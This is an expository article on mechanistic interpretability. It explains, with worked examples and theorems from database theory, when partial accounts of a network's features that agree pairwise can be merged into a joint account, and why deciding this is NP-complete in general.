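# When interpretability findings that agree in pairs cannot be merged into one account of a network

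## Partial accounts of a network and what it means to merge them

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing lists of numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, but nobody chooses what the intermediate numbers, called activations, represent. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out afterward, one piece at a time. One group studies how a language model keeps track of who gave what to whom, while another looks for internal signals that respond to French text. Each group reports a result about some of the network's parts and checks it on some set of inputs.

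A data region is a collection of inputs together with a way of sampling from it. A variable is any quantity one can compute from the network on an input, such as whether an internal signal is on or off. A partial account describes some of the variables on one data region. Understanding the whole network requires merging partial accounts. Every pair of accounts can agree even when no single account fits them all, so the obvious check of comparing them two at a time is not enough to show that they can be merged.

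*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies of the same mechanism, by Chughtai and colleagues (2023) and Stander and colleagues (2024), that reached contradictory conclusions. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, and that their experimental methods had made them impossible to compare directly. Readers of the first two papers could see from the contradiction that something was wrong, but they have no such warning when every pair of accounts agrees.

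### Features, circuits and algorithms

The smallest findings concern a single feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activation space, often a direction, whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal effect on it. Researchers commonly look for features with sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands.

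The directions have no names, so a second language model labels them. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it reads a sample of texts on which the feature is active and writes a short description, typically ten to twenty tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Then a model uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts. The label's score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activity. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which examines Anthropic's use of the same procedure, repeats the advice to treat such labels only as hypotheses.

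A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation, made up of components and connections that together reproduce a given behaviour. In indirect object identification, a much-studied behaviour, a language model should continue "Anna and Tom sat down, and Tom passed the salt to" with "Anna". To test whether a proposed circuit suffices for this, researchers replace all activations outside it with reference values and measure how much of the behaviour remains.

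A finding can also match a whole algorithm to the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits x, y and z. The network might compute x + y first and then add z, or it might produce the same outputs another way. To test the hypothesis that a location L inside the network holds x + y, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) and copies the activations at L, then runs it on (1, 2, 3) with the copy pasted in at L. If L holds x + y, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it held the complete sum, the output would be 15, and if it had no part in the addition, the output would still be 6.

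This operation is an interchange intervention, with (1, 2, 3) as the base input and (4, 5, 6) as the source. It tests causation, which a correlation can't establish because a network may carry information at some location and never use it. Researchers can also test a feature this way by swapping only the part of the activations that lies along the feature's direction. To test a circuit, they swap the activations of its components and check whether the output changes accordingly.

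Real networks seldom pass every such test, so researchers report a score, the interchange intervention accuracy. For a collection D of pairs, each with a base b and a source s, it is

accuracy = (1/|D|) × the number of pairs (b, s) in D for which N(b, L ← s) = H(b, S ← s).

N(b, L ← s) is the network's output on b after the swap at L, and H(b, S ← s) is the algorithm's output on b after the corresponding swap of its intermediate quantity S. The score is one measure of faithfulness, meaning how well an account predicts what the network does.

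### The inputs behind each finding

The experimenter has to choose D. With digits from 0 to 9, the adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs of them. A computer can try all of these, but a language model has too many possible inputs for that. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, therefore define the accuracy relative to a probability distribution over interventions, which the experimenter must supply. The same network and algorithm may get a different score with a different distribution.

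The region can be quite small. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, asked whether the language model BERT internally works out how two words relate in meaning when it judges whether one sentence follows from another. They ran interchange interventions at 36 locations, picked the most promising one, and searched for sets of examples on which BERT behaved as the algorithm would. They found four, with 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, consider the search for a perfect fit too rigid, because a single failed swap disqualifies a set. They also object to relying on the average alone, because if 70 percent of the swaps succeed, the algorithm might be mostly right or it might be a thoroughly misleading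 picture of the network.

A description of what a circuit does depends on a choice of inputs. Barez and colleagues explain that researchers specify a capability by a dataset of queries that exercise it, and a circuit succeeds if it recovers the network's performance on that dataset. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests this with two tasks that a model handles by different mechanisms. The circuit for each task did poorly on the other. The same method, applied to a mixture of the two datasets, found a circuit that was about as faithful on each task as that task's own circuit. This circuit combined components of the two mechanisms, which could not be detected from its faithfulness.

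Feature labels are based on even less text. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model was given at most thirty excerpts per feature, up to ten on which the feature was most active and five from each quartile of its activity. These came from articles totalling about 500,000 tokens, and the labels were tested on a separate set of the same size. A label can score well on such a test and still fail on other text. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) lists eight features whose labels scored above 0.9 but which did not activate on newly generated texts meant to activate them. For three of the eight, the fault may lie with the generated texts, which began with the words that should have activated the feature, but the other five are enough to show that such failures occur.

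A fully stated finding has the form "on this region, these variables behave like this". The simplest version lists only which values of the variables occur together.

### Tables, joins and marginals

Database theory has long dealt with lists of this kind. The definitions below come from *Structure and Complexity of Bag Consistency* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2020), with a network's variables in place of a database's columns. Let F be 1 when a "French" feature is active and 0 otherwise, and let Q and L be defined the same way for a "question" feature and a "long sentence" feature.

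A table is the set of value combinations that occur for some variables. On a region of French questions and English statements, the table for F and Q has two rows and is written {00, 11}. The table does not record how often each combination occurs.

Projecting a table onto some of its variables means deleting the other columns and keeping one copy of each distinct row that remains. A region of French text that includes both questions and statements has the table {10, 11} for F and Q. Its projection onto F is {1}, and its projection onto Q is {0, 1}.

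The join of two tables combines each row of one with every row of the other that has the same values for their shared variables. Suppose the table for F and Q is {00, 11} and the table for Q and L is {01, 10}. The row 00 has Q = 0, so it matches only 01, which gives 001. The row 11 has Q = 1, so it matches only 10, which gives 110. The join is {001, 110}, a table for all three variables.

Where frequencies matter, we replace the table with a probability distribution and the projection with a marginal, which we compute by adding the probabilities of rows that the projection makes equal. If 10 has probability 3/4 and 11 has probability 1/4, the marginal for F puts probability 3/4 + 1/4 = 1 on the value 1, and the marginal for Q puts 3/4 on 0 and 1/4 on 1.

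Two tables are consistent if some table over all their variables projects exactly onto each of them. This is true exactly when both tables have the same projection onto the variables they share. The tables {00, 11} for F and Q and {01, 10} for Q and L both project onto Q as {0, 1}, and their join, {001, 110}, projects back onto each of them. If the second table were {00, 01} instead, the two would be inconsistent, because Q would never be 1 in the second table and the row 11 of the first would match no row there. This comparison assumes that Q is the same quantity in both accounts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that words such as "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different measured quantities in different papers.

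The same criterion holds for distributions. If two of them have the same marginal for Q, then

P(f, q, l) = P(f, q) × P(q, l) / P(q)

is a distribution over all three variables (with zero wherever P(q) is zero) that yields both. Summing over l turns P(q, l) into P(q), which cancels and leaves P(f, q). Summing over f works likewise. But this need not be the only solution. Suppose that Q is always 1, that one account has F equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and that another has the same for L. Then F and L might always be equal, or always opposite, or independent, and neither account can tell. Even a merger of two accounts may therefore say more than anybody has tested.

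A larger collection of tables is pairwise consistent if every two of them are consistent. It is globally consistent if one table over all the variables, called the joint, projects exactly onto each table in the collection. For example, if the tables for F and Q, Q and L, and F and L are all {00, 11}, they are globally consistent, and their joint is {000, 111}.

The tables are globally consistent exactly when joining them all and projecting the result back onto each table's columns recovers every original table in full. Any row of a joint table must agree with some row of each original table, so it is already in the join. If projecting the join fails to recover a row of some table, no joint table can recover it either.

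A globally consistent collection is always pairwise consistent, because deleting columns from the joint table leaves a joint table for any pair. The converse is false, and three tables of two rows each are enough to show this.

### Three regions of a three-bit network

Suppose a network takes three bits (a, b, c) as input, giving eight possible inputs, and has three binary features A, B and C that copy a, b and c. Three teams study the network, each on its own region, and each team describes two of the features.

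| Region | Inputs abc | Features | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a = b | 000, 001, 110, 111 | A and B | {00, 11} |
| 2: b = c | 000, 011, 100, 111 | B and C | {00, 11} |
| 3: a ≠ c | 001, 011, 100, 110 | A and C | {01, 10} |

The first team finds that A and B are always equal, the second that B and C are always equal, and the third that A and C are always opposite. Apart from the column names, these are the tables that Atserias and Kolaitis (2025) use in *Gamma Acyclicity, Annotated Relations, and Consistency Witness Functions* to show that pairwise consistency does not guarantee global consistency. The three pairs of features form a triangle, a kind of loop that an "acyclic" list of variable sets cannot contain.

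Each pair of tables shares one feature. The first and second share B, the first and third share A, and the second and third share C. In each pair, both tables project onto the shared feature as {0, 1}. The frequencies also agree if each team samples its four inputs evenly, because every feature is then active half the time in every region where a team describes it.

The teams can go further and compare notes input by input, because every two regions overlap in two inputs:

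- Regions 1 and 2 share 000 and 111.
- Regions 1 and 3 share 001 and 110.
- Regions 2 and 3 share 011 and 100.

Both teams read the same activations from the same network on each of these inputs. Joining the two teams' tables gives exactly the rows for the shared inputs, so each pair of accounts merges into a correct description of the overlap.

The three tables cannot all be merged into one. The join of the first two is {000, 111}. A equals C in both rows, but A and C differ in every row of the third table, so the join of all three is empty. Its projections are also empty, but each team recorded two rows. No joint distribution fits the tables either, since it would have to make A equal B, B equal C, and A differ from C, all with certainty. Likewise, no input lies in all three regions, because that would require a = b = c and a ≠ c. Six of the eight inputs lie in exactly two regions, and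 the other two, 010 and 101, lie in none.

None of the teams has made a mistake. They mean the same thing by A, B and C, their measurements contain no noise, and every row they recorded came from the same network, which computes all three features on every input. Anybody could run the network on all eight inputs and list the results. Since the network exists, we need to explain in what sense the accounts of it do not merge.

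## Theorems on when pairwise agreement guarantees a joint account

In the three-bit example, no single table over A, B and C projects onto all three teams' tables. Any two of the teams could have merged their accounts, so the failure has to do with how the three sets of features form a loop. A schema lists the sets of variables that a collection of accounts covers. The three teams have the schema AB, BC, AC, where AB is the set containing A and B. Two theorems, published twenty-one years apart, establish which schemas allow such a failure.

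Vorob'ev (1962), in *Consistent Families of Measures and Their Extensions*, proved the theorem for probability distributions, with game theory in mind. Beeri, Fagin, Maier and Yannakakis proved it for database tables in 1983, apparently without knowing of the earlier paper. Vorob'ev called the safe schemas regular, and the database theorists called them acyclic. Later researchers assumed the two terms were equivalent. Atserias and Kolaitis (2020) could not find a proof of this in print, so they wrote one in *Consistency, Acyclicity, and Positive Semirings*.

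The two theorems have the same form. If a schema is acyclic, every pairwise consistent collection of accounts over it is globally consistent, whereas any cyclic schema has at least one pairwise consistent collection that is not globally consistent.

Acyclicity depends only on which variables each account covers, so researchers could check it before running the network.

### Recognising an acyclic schema

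The usual test is a reduction procedure that Graham devised in 1979. It repeats two steps for as long as either applies:

- Delete a variable that occurs in only one set.
- Delete a set that lies inside another set.

The schema is acyclic if nothing is left at the end. The order of the steps does not affect the outcome. The table below shows one round of the procedure on five schemas.

| Schema | After deleting variables found in one set only | After deleting sets inside others | Outcome |
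|---|---|---|---|
| AB, BC, CD (a path) | B, BC, C | BC | acyclic |
| AB, BC, AC (a triangle) | no change | no change | cyclic |
| AB, BC, CD, DA (a 4-cycle) | no change | no change | cyclic |
| ABC, CDE, EFA, ACE | AC, CE, EA, ACE | ACE | acyclic |
| ABC, CDE, EFA | AC, CE, EA | no change | cyclic |

When only one set remains, as for the path, the next round deletes all its variables because they occur in no other set. In the triangle and the 4-cycle, every variable occurs in two sets and no set lies inside another, so the procedure has nothing to delete.

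The last two rows differ only in the set ACE, and adding it turns a cyclic schema into an acyclic one. *Indistinguishability of causal relations from limited marginals* (Budroni, Miklin and Chaves, 2016) uses the same pair of schemas, with other letters, to introduce the procedure. The three outer accounts overlap at the variables A, C and E. The account of ACE records how all three variables behave together, and each outer account only has to agree with it about two of them. Without it, no account covers all three. If researchers withdrew the study of ACE, they would lose the guarantee for the remaining three accounts, even though those accounts had not changed. Database theorists have a stricter notion, β-acyclicity, for schemas that stay acyclic whichever sets one removes.

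Another test uses a graph. Draw a point for each variable and link two points if some account covers both variables. The schema is acyclic exactly when two conditions hold:

- Every loop of four or more points has a shortcut, meaning a link between two points that are not neighbours on the loop.
- Every group of points that are all linked to one another lies inside the variable set of a single account.

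The 4-cycle fails the shortcut condition. The triangle satisfies it because it has no loop of four points. However, A, B and C are all linked to one another, and no single account covers all three.

Readers who take the theorem from the physics literature can easily miss the triangle. Xu and Cabello (2018), in *Necessary and sufficient condition for contextuality from incompatibility*, state the theorem with only the shortcut condition. That is enough for the ideal quantum measurements they consider, because a set of those can be made together whenever every two of them can. Interpretability studies have no such rule, so three teams may record A with B, B with C, and A with C without anyone recording all three together.

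For proving the theorem, the most useful description of an acyclic schema is the running intersection property. It requires an ordering X₁, X₂, …, Xₘ of the variable sets in which, for every i from 2 onward, there is some earlier set Xⱼ with

Xᵢ ∩ (X₁ ∪ … ∪ Xᵢ₋₁) ⊆ Xⱼ.

Each new set's overlap with the union of the earlier sets must lie inside one of those sets. The path has this property in the order AB, BC, CD, because CD shares only C with the earlier sets, and C lies in BC. The sets ABC, CDE, EFA and ACE have it if ACE comes first, because each of the others then shares two corners with the earlier sets, and both corners lie in ACE. No order works for the triangle. If AC comes last, for example, it shares A with one earlier set and C with the other, and neither contains both. Such an ordering exists exactly when the reduction procedure leaves nothing.

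### Merging accounts along an ordering

To prove that an acyclic schema guarantees a joint, we merge the accounts one at a time. Each step uses the formula that merged two accounts of the "French", "question" and "long sentence" features. For accounts of AB and BC it is

P(a, b, c) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) / P(b).

The formula is equivalent to drawing values for A and B from the first account, then drawing a value for C from the rows of the second account that have that value of B. The letter B can also stand for several shared variables, or for none. If there are none, P(b) is 1 and the formula multiplies the two distributions.

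Now take pairwise consistent accounts in an order with the running intersection property. Suppose we have merged the first i − 1 of them into a distribution T that yields each of them as a marginal. For i = 2 this is trivial, because T is the first account. We need to show that we can merge account i with T.

Let Z be the set of variables that account i shares with T. By the running intersection property, Z lies inside the variable set of a single earlier account j. Account j has the same marginal for Z as T, because T yields account j, and the same marginal for Z as account i, because the two accounts are consistent. So T and account i agree on everything they share, and the formula merges them into a new distribution that yields account i and T, and therefore all the earlier accounts. Repeating this step for each remaining account produces a distribution that yields all the accounts.

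For the path AB, BC, CD the result is

P(a, b, c, d) = P(a, b) × P(b, c) × P(c, d) / (P(b) × P(c)).

The same argument works for tables, with the join in place of the formula. On the triangle, it fails at the last step. Merging AB and BC gives a distribution over all three variables, which determines a distribution for A and C together. The account of AC must match that distribution, but the pairwise checks compared AC only with AB on A and with BC on C.

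### Building a failure on every cyclic schema

The other half of the theorem needs a counterexample for each cyclic schema. The simplest case is a loop of n variables A₁, …, Aₙ, with an account for each pair of neighbours, including a last one that links Aₙ back to A₁. In the counterexample, each variable is 0 or 1. In every account except the last, the two variables are always equal, so the table is {00, 11}. In the last account, Aₙ and A₁ always differ, so the table is {01, 10}. The two rows of each table are equally frequent.

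Accounts that share a variable agree about it, because in each account it equals 1 in half of the cases. Accounts that share no variable cannot disagree. The collection is therefore pairwise consistent. But in any row of a joint table, the equalities would make Aₙ equal to A₁, and the last account requires them to differ, so no row can satisfy all the accounts.

With n = 3 this is the three-region example. With n = 4 it is the Popescu–Rohrlich box, a well-known object in physics. *On monogamy of non-locality and macroscopic averages* (Barbosa, 2014) tabulates its probabilities. The failure is harder to notice in longer loops. If we remove any one account, the rest form a path, so by the theorem they can be merged. Researchers could therefore check every set of nine accounts in a loop of ten and find nothing wrong.

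Some cyclic schemas have no such loop. The smallest, apart from the triangle, has four variables and four accounts, ABC, ABD, ACD and BCD, each of which leaves out one variable. Atserias and Kolaitis handle both loops and these schemas with one construction, based on an idea Tseitin used in 1968 to produce logical formulas that are hard to prove. Let d be the number of accounts in which each variable occurs (3 here), and let the variables take the values 0, 1, …, d − 1. Every account except one lists all the rows whose values add up to a multiple of d. The remaining account lists all the rows whose sum leaves remainder 1 when divided by d.

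With d = 3, each account has 9 of the 27 possible rows. Two accounts share two variables, and for any values of those two, exactly one value of the third variable gives the required sum. Each account therefore contains each of the nine combinations of the shared variables exactly once, so the two accounts are consistent.

Suppose some row over all four variables satisfied every account. Each variable occurs in three accounts, so the four sums together would count it three times, and their total would be a multiple of 3. But the four remainders are 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the total leaves remainder 1, and no such row exists. For a loop, d is 2. An even sum then means that two bits are equal and an odd sum means that they differ, so the construction gives the chain of equalities with one exception.

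Pairwise agreement can fail to guarantee a joint account even when the studies do not form a loop and each feature is only on or off, as interpretability researchers often describe it. Barbosa notes that the number of values makes no difference, provided that each variable has at least two. The four-variable schema gives an example. Suppose that each of four teams studies three of the features A, B, C and D and finds that an even number of its three are always active. All four tables are then {000, 011, 101, 110}. Any two teams share two features, and both have seen all four combinations of them. Yet the accounts of ABC and ABD together imply that C equals D, and the other pairs of accounts likewise imply that all four features are equal. Three equal bits have an even sum only if they are all 0. The only row that satisfies every account is therefore 0000, which accounts for just one of the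 four rows that each team recorded, and no team's finding stands out as the exception.

The counterexamples extend to larger cyclic schemas because, as Atserias and Kolaitis show, every cyclic schema contains one of the two patterns. Deleting suitable variables from all the sets, and then deleting any set that lies inside another, leaves either a loop of at least four variables or a schema in which each set omits exactly one variable. (The triangle is the smallest schema of the second kind.) We build the counterexample on this core and then restore the deleted parts. A restored variable gets the same value in every row, and a restored set gets the projection of the table for the set that contains it.

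For ABC, CDE and EFA, the core is the triangle of corners. Let A equal C, let C equal E, and let E differ from A. Then give B, D and F the value 0 throughout:

| Account | Rows |
|---|---|
| ABC | 000, 101 |
| CDE | 000, 101 |
| EFA | 001, 100 |

Each pair of accounts shares one corner, which takes the values 0 and 1 in both. No joint exists for the larger tables, because the corners still contradict one another. If one existed, deleting the constant variables B, D and F from it would give a joint for the triangle.

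### How much a schema settles

Tables that agree in pairs can fail to merge when their schema is cyclic, but they don't always fail. For example, three tables over AB, BC and AC form a triangle, which is cyclic, but they merge if they are all projections of a single table over A, B and C. When a schema is cyclic, researchers have to test the whole collection because pairwise checks aren't enough.

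Researchers can sometimes split the test for a joint account into parts by using larger groups of variables. On the 4-cycle, Budroni and colleagues add a link between two opposite variables, say A and C, which gives the acyclic schema ABC, ACD. The accounts of AB, BC, CD and DA merge exactly when some distributions for ABC and ACD yield all four accounts and agree on the joint distribution of A and C. If direct measurements of ABC and ACD give such distributions, the theorem guarantees a joint distribution for all four variables. Otherwise, researchers must work out whether suitable distributions exist.

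On a cyclic schema, merging accounts one at a time can miss a joint account that exists, so a failed merger is weak evidence that the accounts are incompatible. Atserias and Kolaitis give an example in which the accounts of AB, BC and AC all come from one table of counts. They merge the three accounts in two different orders, and neither result gives back the accounts they started from. Merging BC with AC and then adding AB makes the combination A = 1, B = 2 ten times as frequent as A = 1, B = 1, but in the account of AB it is only twice as frequent.

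On an acyclic schema a joint always exists, but there is usually more than one. Let A, B and C each be active on half of the inputs. One team finds that A and B are independent, and another finds that B and C are independent. The following joints, each with four equally likely rows, all yield both accounts:

| Relation | Rows for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| C equals A | 000, 010, 101, 111 |
| C differs from A | 001, 011, 100, 110 |
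| C is 1 when exactly one of A and B is 1 (A xor B) | 000, 011, 101, 110 |

Any weighted average of these is also a joint, so there are infinitely many. The three relations describe very different networks. C repeats A in one, is the negation of A in another, and depends on both other features in the third.

*Markov Measures and Markov Extensions* (Vorob'ev, 1963) proves that on an acyclic schema every consistent collection of distributions has exactly one Markov joint. A joint is Markov if variables are independent of one another once we know the values of any set that separates them. A set of variables separates two others if removing it breaks every chain of accounts that connects them. On the schema AB, BC, the variable B separates A from C. Merging along a suitable ordering produces the Markov joint, which in the example above gives each of the eight combinations of A, B and C a probability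 of 1/8.

For two accounts, the Markov joint also has the greatest entropy of any possible joint, as Atserias and Kolaitis explain, following a proof Malvestuto published in 1988. Entropy measures how uncertain the outcome is under a distribution, so the Markov joint adds as little as possible to what the accounts contain. This makes it a reasonable default, but it is still an assumption about the network. If C repeats A, the two agree on all of the inputs, but the Markov joint predicts that they agree on only half.

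How much the choice of joint matters depends on the accounts. Suppose instead that A agrees with B on 90 percent of inputs, that B agrees with C on 90 percent, and that all three are still active half the time. In the Markov joint, A and C agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of inputs. Other joints allow only a narrow range, from 80 percent if B never disagrees with A and C on the same input, to 100 percent if it always disagrees with both or neither.

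The tables for A and B and for B and C allow only one joint if B determines A or C. Database theorists call this a functional dependency, and Atserias and Kolaitis show that when a joint has one, the merging formula recovers that joint exactly. Two teams can see the dependency in their own tables. If every value of B in the table for A and B occurs with a single value of A, the same must be true in any joint, so only one joint is possible. A finding that one variable determines another is therefore much more useful for merging than a finding that the two are correlated.

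### Counted and annotated tables

An experiment on a finite sample produces counts of inputs, from which researchers estimate probabilities. Atserias and Kolaitis proved in 2020 that the theorem also holds for bags, the database term for tables that record how often each row occurs. Pairwise consistency again guarantees a joint table of counts exactly when the schema is acyclic. Projection adds up counts just as it adds up probabilities.

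The proof needs some care because the merging formula can give fractions of an input. Suppose two accounts each cover two inputs, with B active on both. In one account A is active on one of the inputs, and in the other C is active on one of them. The formula then assigns half an input to each of the four combinations of A and C being active or inactive. In a joint account with whole-number counts, A and C must be active either on the same input or on different ones.

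Two accounts that agree on their shared variables can always be merged into a joint account with whole-number counts. For each value of the shared variables, we draw a grid whose row totals are the counts in one account and whose column totals are the counts in the other. Both sets of totals have the same sum because the accounts agree on the shared variables. Starting in one corner, we enter the largest number that the cell's row and column allow, then move to the next row or column that still needs filling. This fills the grid with whole numbers, and each cell gives the count for one row of the joint account's table.

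Tables, distributions and counted tables all attach a value to each row. In a 2020 paper on semirings, Atserias and Kolaitis proved a theorem that covers all three. It allows values from any system with addition and multiplication in which nonzero values never add or multiply to zero. Acyclicity is again the exact condition for pairwise agreement to guarantee a joint account, provided that accounts count as consistent when they agree up to a constant factor. This convention suits samples of different sizes, since an account based on 1,000 inputs can then agree with one based on 200.

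Projection only adds values, so the question can be posed without multiplication. *Consistency of Relations over Monoids* (Atserias and Kolaitis, 2023) therefore drops multiplication and considers all systems with an addition in which nonzero values never add to zero. In each of these systems, the same remainder construction as before gives a pairwise consistent collection without a joint on every cyclic schema. So acyclicity is still necessary for pairwise consistency to guarantee a joint, but in some of these systems it is no longer sufficient.

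Their example uses only the values 0, 1 and 2, where 2 means "two or more". In this system 1 + 1 = 2, and 2 + 1 is still 2. The schema is the path AB, BC, CD, and the variables have several values each:

| Account | Rows, with the recorded count of each |
|---|---|
| AB | a₁b₁: 1, a₂b₁: 1, a₃b₂: 2 |
| BC | b₁c₁: 2, b₂c₂: 2 |
| CD | c₁d₁: 1, c₁d₂: 1, c₁d₃: 1, c₂d₄: 2 |

Any two of these accounts can be merged. AB and BC agree that b₁ and b₂ each occur two or more times, and BC and CD agree that c₁ and c₂ each do too. AB and CD share no variable, and they also have a joint account, because a₃b₂ can be combined with both c₁ and c₂.

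The three accounts have no joint account. In the account of BC, b₁ occurs only with c₁ and c₁ only with b₁, so the inputs with b₁ are the same as the inputs with c₁. But the inputs with b₁ must include a₁ and a₂ exactly once each, which makes two inputs, while the inputs with c₁ must include d₁, d₂ and d₃ exactly once each, which makes three. The pairwise check missed this contradiction because both totals were rounded to "two or more". Exact counts would have revealed it, since the number of inputs with both b₁ and c₁ cannot be both two and three.

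Atserias and Kolaitis say that a system of values has the transportation property if, whenever the row totals and column totals of a grid have the same sum, some choice of values in the cells produces those totals. The name comes from the problem of shipping goods from factories to markets. The values in the example lack this property. The row totals are 1 and 1, the column totals are 1, 1 and 1, and both sums round to 2, but no choice of cell values produces these totals. The paper proves that every acyclic schema guarantees a joint exactly when the values have the transportation property, and that testing the path AB, BC, CD is enough to tell whether they do.

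Truth values, whole numbers and nonnegative real numbers all have this property, so the theorem holds for ordinary tables, tables with counts and distributions. Sets combined by union also have it, and one could use them to label each row with the prompts that produced it. For systems without the property, the paper defines a stricter pairwise check, consistency up to the free cover, and proves that it guarantees a joint on every acyclic schema. An interpretability study that reports only whether a combination of features is absent, rare or common may be using a system without the property. If so, the theorem doesn't cover its data, but would if the study recorded exact counts.

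The most recent extension concerns the order of merging. Take the acyclic schema ABC, CDE, EFA, ACE again, and suppose that A and E are always equal while C is independent of both. If we merge ABC and CDE first, the merging formula makes A and E independent given C. This contradicts the EFA account, in which A and E are always equal, even though the four accounts have a joint account. Starting with ACE avoids the problem because ACE already includes the relation between A and E.

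Under a stricter condition, γ-acyclicity, researchers don't need to find a good order for merging. Fagin showed in the 1980s that a schema is γ-acyclic if and only if consistent tables on it can be merged in any order in which each new table shares a variable with those already merged. In 2025 Atserias and Kolaitis extended this to annotated tables whose values have the transportation property, for any merging method that yields a joint account whenever two accounts are consistent. If every account covers just two variables, γ-acyclicity is no stricter than ordinary acyclicity, so researchers can merge a path of such accounts by starting anywhere and working outward.

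## Proofs that deciding whether accounts merge is hard

On a cyclic schema, researchers have to test whether the whole collection of accounts has a joint account. This task is NP-complete, so no known method does it quickly for every collection, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists.

A problem is in NP if anyone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. It is also NP-complete if we can translate every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time, so that a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) gave it a probability of 96 percent in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

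Honeyman, Ladner and Yannakakis proved in *Testing the universal instance assumption* (1980) that deciding whether a collection of tables is globally consistent is NP-complete, even if every table covers just two variables. "Universal instance" is a database term for a joint table.

### Colouring a graph by merging tables

The proof starts from another NP-complete problem, 3-colouring. Given a set of points with links between some of them, the task is to give each point one of three colours so that no link connects two points of the same colour. Atserias and Kolaitis outline how Honeyman and colleagues turn this into a question about tables:

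- Each point becomes a variable with the possible values r, g and b, for red, green and blue.
- Each link becomes a table for the two variables it connects, with the six rows rg, rb, gr, gb, br and bg.

These tables always pass the pairwise check, whether or not the graph has a valid colouring. Two tables that share a variable have the same projection onto it, {r, g, b}, and two tables that share no variable cannot conflict.

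If the tables have a joint, the graph has a colouring. Any row of the joint assigns a colour to every point. For each link, the row matches one of the six rows in that link's table, so the two linked points have different colours.

Conversely, suppose the graph has a valid colouring. This gives only one row of each table, and a joint has to produce all six. But a valid colouring stays valid if we rename the colours, for example by exchanging red and blue everywhere. Three colours can be renamed in six ways, and the six resulting colourings are the rows of a joint. If the ends of a link were originally red and green, the six renamings turn this pair into rg, rb, gr, gb, br and bg, once each. The same happens at every other link, so the joint projects exactly onto every table.

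A joint therefore exists exactly when the graph is 3-colourable. The translation takes little time, since a graph with 100 links gives 100 tables with 600 rows in total. A fast way to decide whether tables merge would therefore also solve 3-colouring quickly, and through it every other problem in NP.

Recording frequencies does not make the problem easier in general. Suppose every row of every table has probability 1/6. If the graph has a valid colouring, the six colourings obtained by renaming its colours, each with probability 1/6, form a joint distribution. If every row instead has a count of 1, the same six colourings with a count of 1 each form a joint table of counts. Neither exists when the graph has no valid colouring.

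### Six accounts of four variables

The smallest graph without a 3-colouring has four points, A, B, C and D, with a link between every two, so it gives six tables. For an interpretability version, suppose each variable records which of three names in a prompt a component of a language model copies. Each of six teams studies a different pair of components and finds that the two never copy the same name, but every other combination occurs.

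Any five of these accounts merge. If we leave out the account of CD, for example, we can colour A red, B green, and both C and D blue. Renaming the colours gives the joint {rgbb, rbgg, grbb, gbrr, brgg, bgrr}, which projects exactly onto the five remaining tables.

The six accounts cannot all be merged, because together they require four points to have different colours and only three colours are available. The first five accounts imply that C and D have the same colour, because both must differ from A and B, which leaves only one colour. The sixth account requires C and D to differ. The graph is symmetric, so each account conflicts in this way with the other five taken together.

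When all features are on/off and each table covers two of them, there is a fast test for whether the tables have a joint. Each row missing from a table is a constraint such as "A is not 1 while B is 0". Deciding whether some assignment of values satisfies a list of such constraints is called 2-SAT, and it has a fast algorithm. Researchers can fix the values in each recorded row in turn and check whether values for the remaining features exist. If they exist for every row, the tables have a joint. However, two on/off features can encode one of three colours, for instance as 01, 10 or 11. Each link then becomes a table for four on/off features, and the problem is again NP-complete.

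*On Minimal Constraint Networks* (2011) proves that the problem is still NP-complete when there is a table for every pair of variables, even with a limit on how many values each variable can have. The difficulty therefore does not depend on gaps in coverage. The colouring proof does not show this, because most graphs leave many pairs of points without a link, and we cannot fill those gaps with tables that permit everything. If we replaced the account of CD in the example with a table of all nine colour combinations, a joint would need rows in which C and D differ, and the other five accounts rule those out.

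The problem is in NP because if a joint exists, a small one does too. Choosing one row of the joint to extend each row of each table gives a joint with at most as many rows as all the tables together. A team that finds a joint can therefore publish a small one, and anybody can check it by projecting it onto each table. There may be no comparably short way to show that a joint does not exist. The four-point example has a one-line argument, but nobody knows how to find a short argument for every large graph without a colouring.

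### Fixed schemas, acyclic schemas and counts

The colouring proof uses more variables and more tables for each larger graph. The problem can become easier if the schema stays fixed while the tables grow, but this depends on what the accounts record:

| Schema | Tables | Probabilities | Counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Cyclic and fixed | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
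| Unrestricted | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

On an acyclic schema, the existence theorem reduces the problem to comparing accounts in pairs, which is fast. Constructing a joint takes more care, because the one given by the merging formula can be enormous. Suppose that 19 accounts cover the neighbouring pairs in a chain of 20 on/off features, and that in each, all four combinations are equally common. The formula then gives a joint with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, but four are enough: 00110011…, 01100110…, 11001100… and 10011001…. In any two neighbouring positions, these rows contain each of 00, 01, 10 and 11 once.

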